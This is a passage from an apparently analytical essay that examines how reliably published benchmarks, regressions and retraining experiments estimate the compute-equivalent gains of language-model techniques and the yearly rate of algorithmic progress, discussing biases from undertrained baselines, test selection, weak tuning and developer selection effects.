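The lower estimate uses Anthropic models that Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) evaluated on eight multiple-choice tests in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. Davidson and colleagues drew a straight line through the baseline scores of the 52- and 175-billion-parameter models and used it to estimate the gain for the smaller one. The gain was between 1.2 (MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge) and 2 (HellaSwag, a test of completing a text sensibly) on seven of the tests, and 0.05 on the eighth, a set of algebra problems called AQuA.

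Lanham and colleagues picked tests that they expected to benefit from explicit reasoning, so they didn't choose them to make the technique look weak. Davidson and colleagues explain the lower gains by noting that the largest PaLM model was undertrained and that the Anthropic tests were mostly less mathematical and symbolic.

### How much undertraining explains

An undertrained model has seen too little text for its size. The Chinchilla rule recommends about 20 training tokens per parameter, but the largest PaLM model was trained on only 1.4. Undertraining made it easier to beat and biased the estimated gain upward.

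The smallest PaLM model had about 90 tokens per parameter, so it was overtrained. The middle model had about 12, which was fairly close to the rule. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers often overtrain small models deliberately because they are cheap to run. When the enhanced model is overtrained, the estimated gain is biased downward, because the model would have scored higher if the same compute had been used better.

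The Chinchilla loss formula allows a rough estimate of these biases. With the corrected constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, a compute-optimal model could reach the largest PaLM model's predicted loss with a little under 60% of the compute. Correcting for this lowers the bound of 9 to about 5. Correcting for both the largest and the smallest model lowers the bound of 67 to about 45. These corrections are uncertain because benchmark scores may not follow loss closely and the formula comes from much smaller training runs. Still, undertraining doesn't seem to account for most of the difference between the two estimates.

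The Anthropic models may not have been well trained either. If they were trained on the same number of tokens, as the survey's calculation assumes, they can't both have been compute-optimal.

### How much the choice of test explains

One can separate the effect of the tests from that of the models by using the same two-point method on PaLM. The table gives the scores that Wei and colleagues report, in per cent, and the gain for the 62-billion-parameter model from a line through the two baselines:

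| Test | 62B, standard | 62B, with reasoning | 540B, standard | Estimated gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (school mathematics) | 48.2 | 46.7 | 69.4 | 0.9 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 65.4 | 68.1 | 78.1 | 1.6 |
| ASDiv (school mathematics) | 58.7 | 61.9 | 72.1 | 1.7 |
| SayCan (planning a robot's actions) | 65.8 | 70.0 | 80.8 | 1.8 |
| StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions) | 58.4 | 63.4 | 68.6 | 2.9 |
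| Date understanding | 29.8 | 44.7 | 49.0 | 5.3 |
| MAWPS (school mathematics) | 61.8 | 80.3 | 79.2 | 9.9 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 9.6 | 29.9 | 17.9 | 200 |
| Sports understanding | 72.1 | 93.6 | 80.5 | 250 |
| AQuA (algebra) | 25.6 | 22.4 | 25.2 | 30 million |
| Letter concatenation | 6.8 | 85 | 7.6 | about 10⁹² |

Five of the eleven gains are below 3, close to the range from the Anthropic models. Every row uses the same two models, so undertraining can't explain why one gain is 1.6 and another is 250. The choice of test matters far more, but a test's subject doesn't fully explain the differences, because two of the school mathematics tests have gains below 2.

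The two estimates also differ in prompting and fine-tuning, which Davidson and colleagues don't discuss. Lanham and colleagues used a prompt that told the model to think step by step instead of giving it solved examples with written reasoning, and their models had already been fine-tuned as helpful assistants. Either difference may explain some of the gap in gains.

The gain also depends on model size. On HellaSwag, reasoning lowered the 175-billion-parameter model's score from 71% to 66%, so the gain at that size is below 1. The estimate of 2 applies only to the 52-billion-parameter model.

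### AQuA and baselines that don't improve

Reasoning improved the score on AQuA, but the estimated compute-equivalent gain was 0.05, which would normally mean that reasoning makes a model perform like one with a twentieth of its training compute. The estimate was below 1 because the larger Anthropic baseline had scored lower than the smaller one, so the fitted line sloped downward.

In the two-point formula, the gain is the ratio of the baselines' compute (here 175/52, or about 3.4) raised to an exponent, which is the technique's improvement divided by the improvement from scaling. A gain of 0.05 requires an exponent of about −2.5, so the technique must have added about 2.5 points for every point that the baseline lost with scale. If the baseline had fallen by 2 points, for example, reasoning would have had to add 5. Adding 10 points would have given an even lower gain of about 0.002.

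Davidson and colleagues call the result meaningless and note that reasoning helped the larger model a great deal. Lanham and colleagues report that this model scored 28% on AQuA without reasoning and 43% with it.

PaLM's AQuA scores produce the opposite absurdity, a gain of 30 million for a technique that made the model worse. Reasoning lowered the 62-billion-parameter model's score by 3.2 points, and the baseline score fell by 0.4 points from that model to the largest one. Dividing the first change by the second gives an exponent of 8, which is positive because both changes are negative. The test has 254 questions, so 0.4 points is a single question. If the largest model had answered two more questions correctly without reasoning, the formula would have given a gain of one 30-millionth.

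AQuA's questions have five answer choices, so guessing scores 20%. Without written reasoning, models do little better at any size. Wei and colleagues also tested five versions of LaMDA, another Google model family, ranging from 422 million to 137 billion parameters. With standard prompting, all five scored between 22.3% and 25.5%. Because more compute barely changes the baseline, whether the fitted line rises or falls is largely luck.

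When a baseline barely improves with scale, the estimated gain becomes enormous. On letter concatenation, PaLM's baseline improved by only 0.8 points between the two larger sizes, while reasoning added 78. The ratio of those two numbers leads to an estimate of 10⁹², which is almost no guide to how useful the technique is. The pairwise bound of 67 is more plausible but has the same weakness, because a technique that raised the smallest model's score from 2.6% to only 8% would also have produced it.

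### Tasks that no bare model can do

With names of four words instead of two, PaLM scored 0.0% under standard prompting at every size. Reasoning raised the largest model's score to 63%. No amount of compute in the data raises the score under standard prompting above zero, so C′ cannot be estimated and the gain is undefined. The pairwise rule still gives a bound of more than 67, because the smallest PaLM model scored 0.2% with reasoning and the largest scored 0.0% without it.

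For the same reason, the survey gives no gain for many agents. Davidson and colleagues suggest comparing two agent programs instead, or using tests such as HumanEval, on which a bare model can compete. Omitting these techniques may bias the overall picture downward, because it excludes cases where an enhancement makes a new kind of task possible.

### Comparisons across model families

The survey's estimates for Toolformer and Orca compare models from different families. The smaller model differs from the larger one in design and training data as well as in the technique, so the calculated gain includes the effects of all three.

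The bound of 20 for Toolformer is probably biased upward. *Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu et al., 2023) describes the model as often competitive with much larger ones. The main comparison is with GPT-3, which was trained on fewer than 2 tokens per parameter, while GPT-J, the model Toolformer is built on, was trained on more than 60. Correcting both models for this with the same loss formula as before lowers the bound to about 15. The formula can't correct for differences in their training text.

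Training decisions alone can change which model performs better. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla outperformed Gopher and models with 178 and 530 billion parameters, and no post-training enhancement explains the difference. A researcher comparing models from different families could easily attribute such an advantage to a prompt or a tool.

For Orca, the direction of the bias is unclear. Its base model, LLaMA, was trained on about 77 tokens per parameter and may have benefited from newer methods than GPT-3.5, which would bias the gain upward. But ChatGPT was also fine-tuned to follow instructions, which would bias the gain downward because Orca had to match a model that already had enhancements. The guess about ChatGPT's training compute adds further uncertainty.

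Davidson and colleagues count only these two estimates as comparisons across families. The estimates for LATS arguably belong with them, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed how GPT-4's design and data differ from GPT-3.5's. If GPT-4 had better training methods, beating it was harder than beating a larger GPT-3.5 would have been, and the bound of 10 is too low.

An appendix to the survey mentions that scaling laws could correct for differences in architecture, but the survey makes no such correction.

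### Choosing tests, metrics and baselines

Researchers who introduce a technique choose how to test it, and they have reasons to choose tests that show it at its best. Wei and colleagues expect chain-of-thought prompting to help most when the task needs several steps of reasoning, the model is large, and the scaling curve is relatively flat. Focusing on these conditions was sensible for a paper about problems that scale alone doesn't solve. But a flat curve also makes the compute-equivalent gain large, so a gain calculated from such tests will be higher than the technique's gain on ordinary tests.

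Davidson and colleagues describe another form of selection. A paper provides enough data to estimate a compute-equivalent gain only if it includes larger baseline models, and researchers are more likely to include them if the comparison favors their technique. If the small enhanced model performs much worse than the larger baselines, they may leave those baselines out, and a survey like this one then misses the technique.

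The choice of metric can affect the estimated gain more than the choice of technique. InstructGPT's gain is more than 3,900 when measured by how often human judges prefer its answers, but there is no gain on many standard language tests. Training rewarded the model for answers that people prefer, so the preference score measures what the developers were optimizing. Davidson and colleagues call this score overly optimistic. They also obtained the 3,900 by multiplying a bound of 30 for one stage of fine-tuning by a bound of 130 for the next, although they suspect elsewhere that combined techniques usually achieve less than the product of their separate gains.

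Even a test run in good faith can have a weak baseline. The experiment where a model learned from its own programming puzzles showed a gain of 22, but relative to models that had not been fine-tuned for programming. A related experiment had a stronger baseline, a small model fine-tuned on a larger model's unchecked solutions. Fine-tuning raised the small model's score from 7.5% to 21.5% with unchecked solutions, and to 38.2% when an interpreter had first checked that the solutions worked. Nearly half of the improvement therefore came from fine-tuning on programming solutions at all, rather than from checking them.

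Selecting results can also hide failures. Toolformer had access to a translation system but showed no significant improvement on translation, which corresponds to a compute-equivalent gain of about 1. The survey's text reports this, but its summary table lists only the benchmarks where the gain exceeds 20.

### Retests with equal tuning

The clearest evidence that weak baselines inflate published improvements comes from optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a model's parameters during training. AdamW has long been the standard optimizer, and papers introducing alternatives often report that the new optimizer trains language models 1.4 to 2 times faster. Wen, Hall and colleagues suspected that many of these papers had compared a carefully tuned new method with a poorly tuned AdamW (*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, 2025).

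They compared eleven optimizers, including AdamW, on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters and one to eight times the amount of data that the Chinchilla rule prescribes. They tuned each optimizer's hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters, in three stages:

1. For every optimizer, they varied one hyperparameter at a time, kept any change that clearly lowered the loss, and repeated the process until nothing helped. They did this for six combinations of model size and data.
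2. They identified the hyperparameters whose best values change with scale and tuned only those for six further combinations.
3. They fitted formulas to the best values and used them to set the hyperparameters of the 1.2-billion-parameter models. A full search for AdamW at that size improved the loss by no more than 0.003.

Their measure of speedup is essentially a compute-equivalent gain. For each model size, they fitted a curve to AdamW's loss as a function of training tokens, found how many tokens AdamW would need to match the other optimizer, and divided that by the number the other optimizer used. The models are the same size, so the ratio of tokens is also the ratio of compute, apart from an overhead that good implementations keep below 10% per step. The curve has three constants and is usually fitted to only four data points, which leaves little room to check the fit here either.

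Many earlier papers ran their AdamW baseline with settings from GPT-3. Changing only the learning rate made it up to twice as fast on a 100-million-parameter model, a gain as large as the speedup claimed for several new optimizers. No optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW, and the best ones were only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion parameters. At that size, their lower loss no longer led to better benchmark scores. AdamW averaged 67.2% over ten tests, compared with 67.0% for Muon, one of the strongest alternatives.

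The paper that introduced Soap, another optimizer, was one of the papers whose claims were close to the retest result. It reported a speedup of 1.4 over an AdamW baseline that Soap's developers had tuned separately. Wen and colleagues also cite a 2021 study by Schmidt and colleagues, which found that unequal tuning could explain most of the speedups claimed for an earlier generation of optimizers.

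Poor tuning can also make a new method's gain look smaller than it is. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) derives rules for adjusting each optimizer's hyperparameters as models grow. With these rules, the optimizers Muon, Soap and Shampoo remained about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With incorrect scaling, the speedup quickly disappeared. Small tuning errors matter because, as Qiu and colleagues note, a 2% difference in loss can correspond to a 40% difference in estimated compute.

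In both studies, the advantage is well below the twofold speedup reported in many of the original papers, but the studies differ on whether it shrinks in larger models.

Optimizers are used during the main training, so these numbers don't transfer directly to post-training enhancements. But researchers can similarly put more effort into a new prompt than into the baseline prompt. Wei and colleagues had three people write reasoning examples for a task about tracking coin flips. The largest LaMDA model scored 99.6% with one person's examples and 71.4% with another's, compared with about 50% under standard prompting. In preliminary experiments, the researchers also tried to strengthen the baseline by doubling the number of examples in the standard prompt, but it still didn't catch up.

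The effect of a weak baseline depends on the size of the gain. If better tuning makes a baseline twice as efficient, a claimed gain of 2 disappears, while a bound of 26 falls to 13. A better prompt instead adds points to the baseline's score, and where scores rise slowly with compute, a few points can correspond to a very large factor in compute.

### Whether the errors average out

Davidson and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems but argue that many uncertain estimates can still be informative together. They say their estimates show that cheap enhancements can match a ten- or hundredfold increase in training compute. They add that experiments could identify the most misleading estimates, which researchers could then correct or exclude.

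Averaging reduces random error but not a bias that all the estimates share. If fourteen estimates each have an independent random error of about a factor of 4, the typical error of their geometric mean is 4^(1/√14), or a factor of about 1.4. With 1,400 estimates, it would be only about 4%. But if a shared bias also makes every estimate three times too high, the average is still three times too high, however many estimates there are. Taking the median protects against extreme values such as 10⁹², but it doesn't remove a shared bias either.

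Undertrained large baselines, weakly tuned baselines, tests with flat scaling curves, selective reporting of favorable results and keeping the highest pair from each benchmark all raise the estimated gain. But many of the survey's figures are lower bounds, so the true gains may be much higher, and a few baselines had advantages that lower the estimate.

If every estimate were too high by a factor of 3, that would matter for the survey's main conclusion. Its summary table gives estimated gains for thirteen techniques, counting fine-tuning on cleaned data once, with its figure of 5 for science tests. Twelve of the thirteen have a gain above 5 on at least one benchmark. Dividing every figure by 3 would reduce that number to six. It isn't known whether the real bias is that large, and it surely varies between techniques.

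Comparing estimates with different weaknesses can reveal a bias that more estimates of the same kind would share. The Anthropic results were useful for this because they came from another model family and, apart from AQuA, from tests that the technique's inventors hadn't chosen. They implied much lower gains than the PaLM results did.

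## Pooling results from many papers into one regression

Davidson and colleagues estimate gains one paper at a time, so most of their figures depend on two or three baseline models. A regression can use scores from hundreds of papers, and it also requires no new training runs. The analyst collects published models whose size, amount of training data and release date are known, then fits an equation that predicts their scores from these three variables. The date term measures how much models improved without getting bigger or training on more text, and the size and data terms convert that improvement into an equivalent amount of compute.

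With hundreds of models, one can measure the scatter around the fit and get a usable error estimate from it. One can also test the equation on models left out of the fit. But the models come from different teams, which trained and tested them in different ways.

### A scaling law with a date in it

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, applied this method to the field's progress from 2012 to 2023. They collected over 400 models, mostly from about 200 papers, with perplexity scores on WikiText (Wikipedia articles) or Penn Treebank (an older standard text collection). About 231 of these had all the information they needed. They used at most three models from any one paper, because models from the same paper tend to share errors.

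Their equation extends the Chinchilla formula, in which loss depends on the number of parameters N and training tokens D. They assume that better methods act like a bigger model and a bigger dataset, and that both effects grow exponentially with the year Y:

L = E + (A/N^α) × e^(−α_year(Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^β) × e^(−β_year(Y − Y₀))

Y₀ is a reference year. The ratio α_year/α is the yearly growth rate of "effective" parameters, and β_year/β is the corresponding rate for data. Compute is proportional to N × D, so the two rates add up to the growth rate of effective compute.

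Ho and colleagues compared around 90 versions of the equation by fitting each to all the models but one and predicting the one left out. Their preferred version omits E, the loss that no amount of compute removes, because they couldn't determine it from the data. It also uses separate values of A and B for each benchmark.

The fitted rates are about 0.06 a year for parameters (0.004/0.068) and 0.90 a year for data (0.036/0.040). They sum to 0.96, so the compute needed for a given loss halves every ln 2/0.96 years, or 8.7 months. Ho and colleagues report the median from repeated resampling of the data, 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The median corresponds to a compute-equivalent gain of about 2.7 per year, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3.

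Neither date coefficient is statistically significant alone. The estimated gain from parameters is larger in resamples where the gain from data is smaller, and only the total is fairly stable. The total also depends on how training data is defined. Counting repeated passes over the same text, and dropping models with an unknown number of passes, shortens the median halving time to 3.5 months, with an interval of 1.4 to 20.9 months. This corresponds to a gain of about 11-fold a year instead of 2.7-fold.

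According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a recalculation with updated data has since widened the interval to 1.5–64 a year around the original central estimate of 3. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) still uses the original interval.

Small differences in the yearly rate compound into very large differences in the total gain over a decade. Ho and colleagues extrapolate to a total gain of about 22,000 between 2014 and 2023, a figure that Gundlach and colleagues later tested with new training runs. Over ten years, the low end of the original interval would give a gain of about 340 and the high end about 100 million. No comparison in the dataset shows a gain as large as 10,000, and the equation assumes that each year's progress gives the same factor of gain at every scale.

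### Extracting the gain of one innovation

The date term combines every improvement made in a given period. To isolate one improvement, the regression needs a term for whether each model uses it. Ho and colleagues added such a term for the transformer, a design that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and that nearly all current language models use. The dataset had 103 transformers and 127 other models, mostly recurrent networks, an older design that processes text one token at a time.

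They multiplied the predicted loss by a constant between 0 and 1 for transformers only. The fitted constant lowers loss by 4.6%, with a 95% interval of 3.0% to 7.0%. They then calculated how much more compute would lower loss by the same amount, which gave a compute-equivalent gain of 7.2, with an interval of 3.3 to 45.7. This gain equals roughly two years of progress at the median rate.

The interval for the gain is much wider than the one for the loss because loss falls slowly with compute. A 4.6% reduction in loss corresponds to a gain of 7.2 only if loss is proportional to compute to the power of about −0.024. With that exponent fixed, reductions of 3.0% and 7.0% would give gains of about 3.6 and 21. The rest of the width comes from uncertainty about how loss depends on model size and data, which makes the conversion from loss to compute uncertain.

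Three other features of the calculation make the estimate less informative than the sample size suggests:

- The constant is always below 1, so the equation can't give a gain below 1. An interval that excludes "no benefit" was therefore guaranteed.
- The figure of 7.2 applies at 10²⁵ FLOP, but about 80% of the models with known compute used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP. At 10²² FLOP, the estimate is 6.6, with an interval of 3.2 to 28.2.
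- Transformers are newer than most of the models they replaced, so the date term and the transformer term compete to explain the same improvement. Only years in which researchers published both designs help to separate them.

Ho and colleagues say their model can't reliably measure specific innovations and that experiments are better suited to that. The transformer was an unusually favorable case, since nearly half the models used it. Most post-training enhancements appear in far fewer comparable results, and Ho and colleagues deliberately left such techniques out.

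### Scores that don't mean the same thing

Within one paper, all the models usually take a test under the same conditions. In a pooled dataset the conditions vary, and the effects can be as large as years of progress. Ho and colleagues estimate that one year of better pretraining methods lowers perplexity by around 10%. They list several differences in training and testing that have effects of this size or larger:

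| Difference between papers | Effect on perplexity |
|---|---|
| Splitting words into smaller tokens | about 30% lower in one older design |
| Undoing artifacts in how WikiText-103 splits text | about 10% lower |
| Moving through the test text in longer steps | about 10% higher |
| Adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to the training data | from 8.27 to 5.59 in one model |

The last of these equals almost four years of progress at 10% a year. If such differences are unrelated to the date, they add noise and widen the interval. If researchers gradually adopted more favorable procedures, the date term includes the effect of those changes, which then looks like better algorithms.

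Ho and colleagues consider the yearly change in test procedures too small to explain their result. When they added a term for vocabulary size, the halving time barely changed, at 8.0 months. This suggests that differences in vocabulary size don't distort the estimate much, but many papers don't report enough detail to correct for other differences.

Some differences are hard to classify. Models now read longer passages at once, which improves their predictions. By a rough calculation, this could account for 10% to 60% of the improvement that the regression attributes to algorithms. But handling long passages is partly an algorithmic achievement, so removing the effect entirely would also be wrong.

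### Selection bias

A more fundamental problem is that developers choose how much compute to use, and their choice may depend on how good their methods are. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that Ho and colleagues' equation gives every developer the same efficiency in a given year, although some have better methods than others.

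If developers with better methods also train on more data, their models do well for both reasons, but the regression attributes the whole gain to data. It therefore overestimates the value of data, attributes too little of the improvement to the date, and underestimates algorithmic progress. If a developer with better methods can instead lead the market with a modest dataset while its rivals compensate with more data, the regression underestimates the value of data and overestimates algorithmic progress.

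Whitfill proves this for a simplified equation with only the data term. Let r be the true yearly growth in data efficiency and g the yearly growth in dataset size, both as logarithms. Let c be the covariance between a model's hidden efficiency and the logarithm of its dataset size, and v the variance of log dataset size after removing its trend over time. With a large enough sample, the regression gives:

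estimated rate = r − (r + g) × c/(v + c)

A positive c lowers the estimate and a negative c raises it, as long as v + c doesn't fall below zero. More data doesn't reduce this error, because the formula already assumes an unlimited sample. The confidence interval doesn't account for the error either.

To see how large the bias might be, Whitfill simulated results using the real dataset sizes and dates, with true progress set at 45% a year. A correlation of 0.5 between efficiency and dataset size lowered the estimate to 16.5%, and a correlation of −0.5 raised it to 93%. These numbers depend heavily on how much efficiency is assumed to vary between developers.

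#### The factor of nine

Whitfill also compares the fitted effect of data with experiments. The exponent β is about 0.37 in the Chinchilla training runs, where the methods stayed fixed, but 0.04 in the pooled regression. The rate of progress is β_year/β, so replacing 0.04 with 0.37 divides it by about nine. Applied to the overall rate, this would reduce the yearly gain from 2.7 to about 1.1, and compute requirements would halve every six years instead of every eight months.

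Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate and says the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. The correction also leaves β_year unchanged, although the same selection would bias it too. In the simplified equation, a bias large enough to reduce β from 0.37 to 0.04 would also add about 0.33 × g to β_year. The published β_year is only 0.036, so if datasets grew by more than about 12% a year, the true value would be negative. Whitfill's simulation results imply growth closer to 160% a year. That would mean methods of using data got much worse throughout the period, which isn't credible, so selection can't explain most of the gap.

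Ho and colleagues had already offered another explanation for the low exponent. Most of their models fall in a range of compute where the Chinchilla law and an earlier law with a much smaller exponent have similar slopes, so the data can't easily distinguish them. The two exponents also describe slightly different things, because the experimental one applies only to the loss above the floor E, while the preferred regression has no floor. Adding a floor barely changed the fitted exponent, but the fitted floor was about zero, so this was a weak test of whether the floor matters.

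Anson Ho, the paper's first author, accepts the objection in the Epoch AI article, calling the assumption of equal efficiency across developers clearly false and the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". The article still defends a rate of progress of "several times per year", partly because different approaches give similarly high estimates. That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the approaches use published models whose developers chose their own compute.

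Whitfill suggests experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random. Another option is to find an event that changed how much compute developers used without affecting the quality of their algorithms.

### Adding a term for each developer

A newer regression, from *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026), includes some of the variation that Ho and colleagues' equation leaves out. It predicts the log-odds of a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, from the model's training compute, release period and developer. The data cover 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025. The developer terms account for any advantage that a company has throughout those years.

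A tenfold increase in compute raises the log-odds by 0.789, and moving from the first period to the last raises them by 0.692. Dividing the benefit by the slope, as for a single paper's scaling curve, gives a shared gain of 10^(0.692/0.789), or 7.5. The midpoints of the two periods are about 1.6 years apart, so the gain is a factor of roughly 3.5 a year, close to Ho and colleagues' figure. But the gain had already reached 7.8 by the middle period, so the regression shows no shared progress after that.

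The estimate changes greatly with the sample, as the coefficients that Mertens and colleagues report for four groups of models show:

| Models in the regression | Number | Log-odds per tenfold compute | Implied shared gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 809 | 0.79 | 7.5 |
| Ten major developers | 122 | 0.89 | 2.2 |
| Major developers, smaller models | 61 | 1.10 | 1.7 |
| Major developers, larger models | 61 | 0.47 | 51 |

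The gains of 2.2 and 1.7 aren't statistically distinguishable from no progress. The estimate of 51 is so high partly because the slope for large models is so low. Pooling has made the slope more precise within each sample, but the choice of sample still changes the estimated gain by a factor of 30.

The number of models also overstates the amount of independent evidence, because many are fine-tuned versions of the same base models. On the main leaderboard that Mertens and colleagues used, 770 models come from only 211 base models.

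The results confirm that hidden efficiency varies a lot, with some developers getting up to 61 times as much from their compute as others. After accounting for developer and period, models at the 90th percentile are still 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. Including developer terms in the regression can't remove selection within a company, such as when it spends more on the model whose early tests went best.

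### Joining benchmarks on one scale

A regression over several years needs a benchmark that stays useful throughout, but most become too easy within a year or two. The 2025 Rosetta Stone paper, which also has Anson Ho as first author, avoids this problem with its common capability scale, fitted to 1,324 benchmark scores. Ho and colleagues use an S-shaped curve to predict each score from the difference between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. They can then compare two models that were never scored on the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks that were used.

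They relate a model's capability to its training compute F by a straight line:

capability = k × ln F + b

Here k is the benefit of compute and b is the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, the yearly compute-equivalent gain is e^(Δb/k). The estimate of k comes from Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1 families, each trained with one recipe, so differences in methods between developers don't distort the slope. The average k is 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. The gain is therefore e^(0.297/0.168), or a factor of about 6 a year.

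Using families brings back the small-sample problem, because each family has only four models. The slope from LLaMA 3.1 implies a gain of 20 a year, compared with 5 and 4 from the older families. Across the three families, the estimates and their intervals range from 1 to 50.

Ho and colleagues also tried other methods on much of the same data:

| Method | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Slope from three LLaMA families | 6 | 1 to 50 |
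| Slope from all models, ignoring release date | 2.7 | 1.1 to 6.5 |
| One regression on compute and date | 20 | 7 to 40 |
| Models of similar capability, compared directly | 10 | 2 to 400 |

The second and third methods differ mainly in whether the regression includes the date. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better techniques, so a regression without the date attributes some of the improvement from better techniques to compute, which gives a k of 0.22. Including the date lowers k to about 0.12 and raises the estimated gain from 2.7 to 20. The two estimates' confidence intervals don't overlap because each reflects the scatter in the data but not the choice of equation.

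Adding newer models doesn't necessarily make the estimates more reliable. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists as a weakness of the existing data that compute figures for models released since 2024 are uncertain. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from the main analysis because the compute for their final training run doesn't include the compute used to train the model they learned from. Developers often don't disclose distillation, so some distilled models probably remain in the data.

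### The estimate of 60 times a year

Aaron Scher reached a much higher figure by directly comparing models of similar capability. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) summarizes the analysis, which measures how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. This "catch-up" progress may be faster than progress by the leaders, because later developers can learn from earlier models' outputs.

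Scher combined Epoch AI's compute estimates with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each threshold (5, 10, 15 and so on), Scher picked out the models that reached it with less compute than any before them, then fitted a line to their compute over time. A weighted average of the slopes gives a 57-fold reduction in compute a year, rounded to 60, while the median is 16-fold.

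Although the dataset covers dozens of models, each line has only two to eight points. The slope at a threshold of 45 implies a 30,000-fold reduction a year, compared with only 2.1-fold at the next threshold, 50. The line for 45 starts with xAI's Grok 3, and about a week later Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same threshold with much less estimated compute. Scher acknowledges that algorithms didn't improve tenfold in that week. Leaving out the threshold of 45 and keeping the same weights lowers the overall estimate from 57 to about 25.

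Short intervals produce the most extreme slopes. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used around a fifth of the compute. Continuing at that rate for a year would give a gain of a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million. Choosing the model that used the least compute at each point also adds bias, because a model whose compute is badly underestimated is especially likely to be chosen. Errors of this kind produced estimates of about 200× a year in an early version of Scher's analysis.

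One commenter objected that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, which many people think used compute inefficiently, were driving the result. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the weighted average fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The commenter then withdrew that claim.

The commenter also objected that the slopes show the method is unreliable. By construction they can't be below 1, and across Scher's selections of models they range from 1.15 to about 30,000. Including Grok 4 raises the maximum to 2.65 × 10¹⁶. A method that measured one underlying rate shouldn't be so sensitive to the threshold or to a single model. Even the median depends on the compute estimates and on how the method selects models.

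Scher replied that the results don't justify confidence in any particular number, but that even the lower estimates were mostly above the earlier figure of 3 a year. Scher's overall estimate is 20, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. The commenter agreed that 3 is too low for catch-up progress, which includes improvements from post-training and distillation that the 2024 regression left out.

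## What new training runs show about the published estimates

Apart from the optimizer retests, the estimates so far come from models trained for other purposes. With new training runs, researchers can keep the data, the model size and most settings fixed and change only the technique, so differences between teams can't be mistaken for a gain. Two studies have done this for several components of modern language models. They show how well published results predict a gain, but they cover only the main stage of training, so they don't directly check the survey's figures for prompting or tools.

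### Five components at two model sizes

Sanderson and colleagues trained small versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. At each size, they trained a baseline for 50,000 steps and recorded its final loss. They then trained a model with a technique added and counted the steps it needed to reach the same loss. Compute per step is roughly constant at a given size, so the compute-equivalent gain is 50,000 divided by that count. If the modified model never reached the baseline's final loss, they compared how many steps each model took to reach the modified model's best loss.

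They tested five techniques:

- Layer normalization rescales the numbers passing through the model to keep them in a steady range.
- Rotary embeddings tell the model how far apart two tokens are.
- FlashAttention speeds up attention, the step in which a transformer compares each token with earlier ones, by moving less data in and out of the chip's memory.
- Multi-query attention shares some parameters between the parallel parts of attention, which saves memory when people use the model.
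- Sparse attention compares each token with only some of the earlier ones.

Sanderson and colleagues also estimated each gain from published papers, so we can compare the two methods:

| Technique | Gain from published papers | Measured at 50M | Measured at 110M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | 1.67 | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings | 1.7 | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | 1 | 1.06 | 1.00 |
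| Multi-query attention | 1 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 4.8 to 7 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalization, rotary embeddings and FlashAttention together | no estimate | 3.48 | 1.80 |

For layer normalization and rotary embeddings, the published results gave a good estimate, between the two measured gains. The estimate for sparse attention was 5 to 14 times too high. It relies on running times, including the speed of single passes through the model, and sparse attention saves the most time on very long texts. Savings in running time can also differ a lot from savings in compute. FlashAttention cut the larger model's training from 484 minutes to 320, but its compute-equivalent gain is 1 because the number of operations barely changes.

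The measured gain of 0.96 for sparse attention is also doubtful. The larger model reached a loss of 3.418 with sparse attention, while the baseline's best was 3.542. The model with sparse attention must therefore have passed the baseline's final loss before its own last step, which means a gain of at least 1 by the study's definition. The gain of 0.93 measured for multi-query attention has the same problem. If the losses are right, sparse attention helped the larger model almost as much as rotary embeddings did.

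The combined gain from layer normalization, rotary embeddings and FlashAttention fell by nearly half when the model roughly doubled in size, although Sanderson and colleagues describe all three as compute-independent, meaning that they help at every scale. But two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and training stopped long before the roughly 600,000 steps a full-size model of this kind needs to converge.

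The study's largest gains come from published results, not its own experiments. It bases its estimate of 20 to 50 for the transformer on translation results in the paper that introduced the design. The upper end comes from comparing one transformer with an ensemble, a group of models that produce an answer jointly, which takes more compute to train than any one of its members.

The estimate of 7 to 11 for mixture of experts, which uses only some of a model's parameters for each token, also comes from published figures. The 11 is the ratio of Llama 3.1-405B's chip hours to DeepSeek-V3's, but the two models ran on different chips and differ in many other ways. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* explains that the team left out mixture of experts because of limited compute and chose techniques that recurred across model families. Such techniques are probably better than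 average, so the measured gains may not be typical of published proposals.

### Small gains that don't multiply

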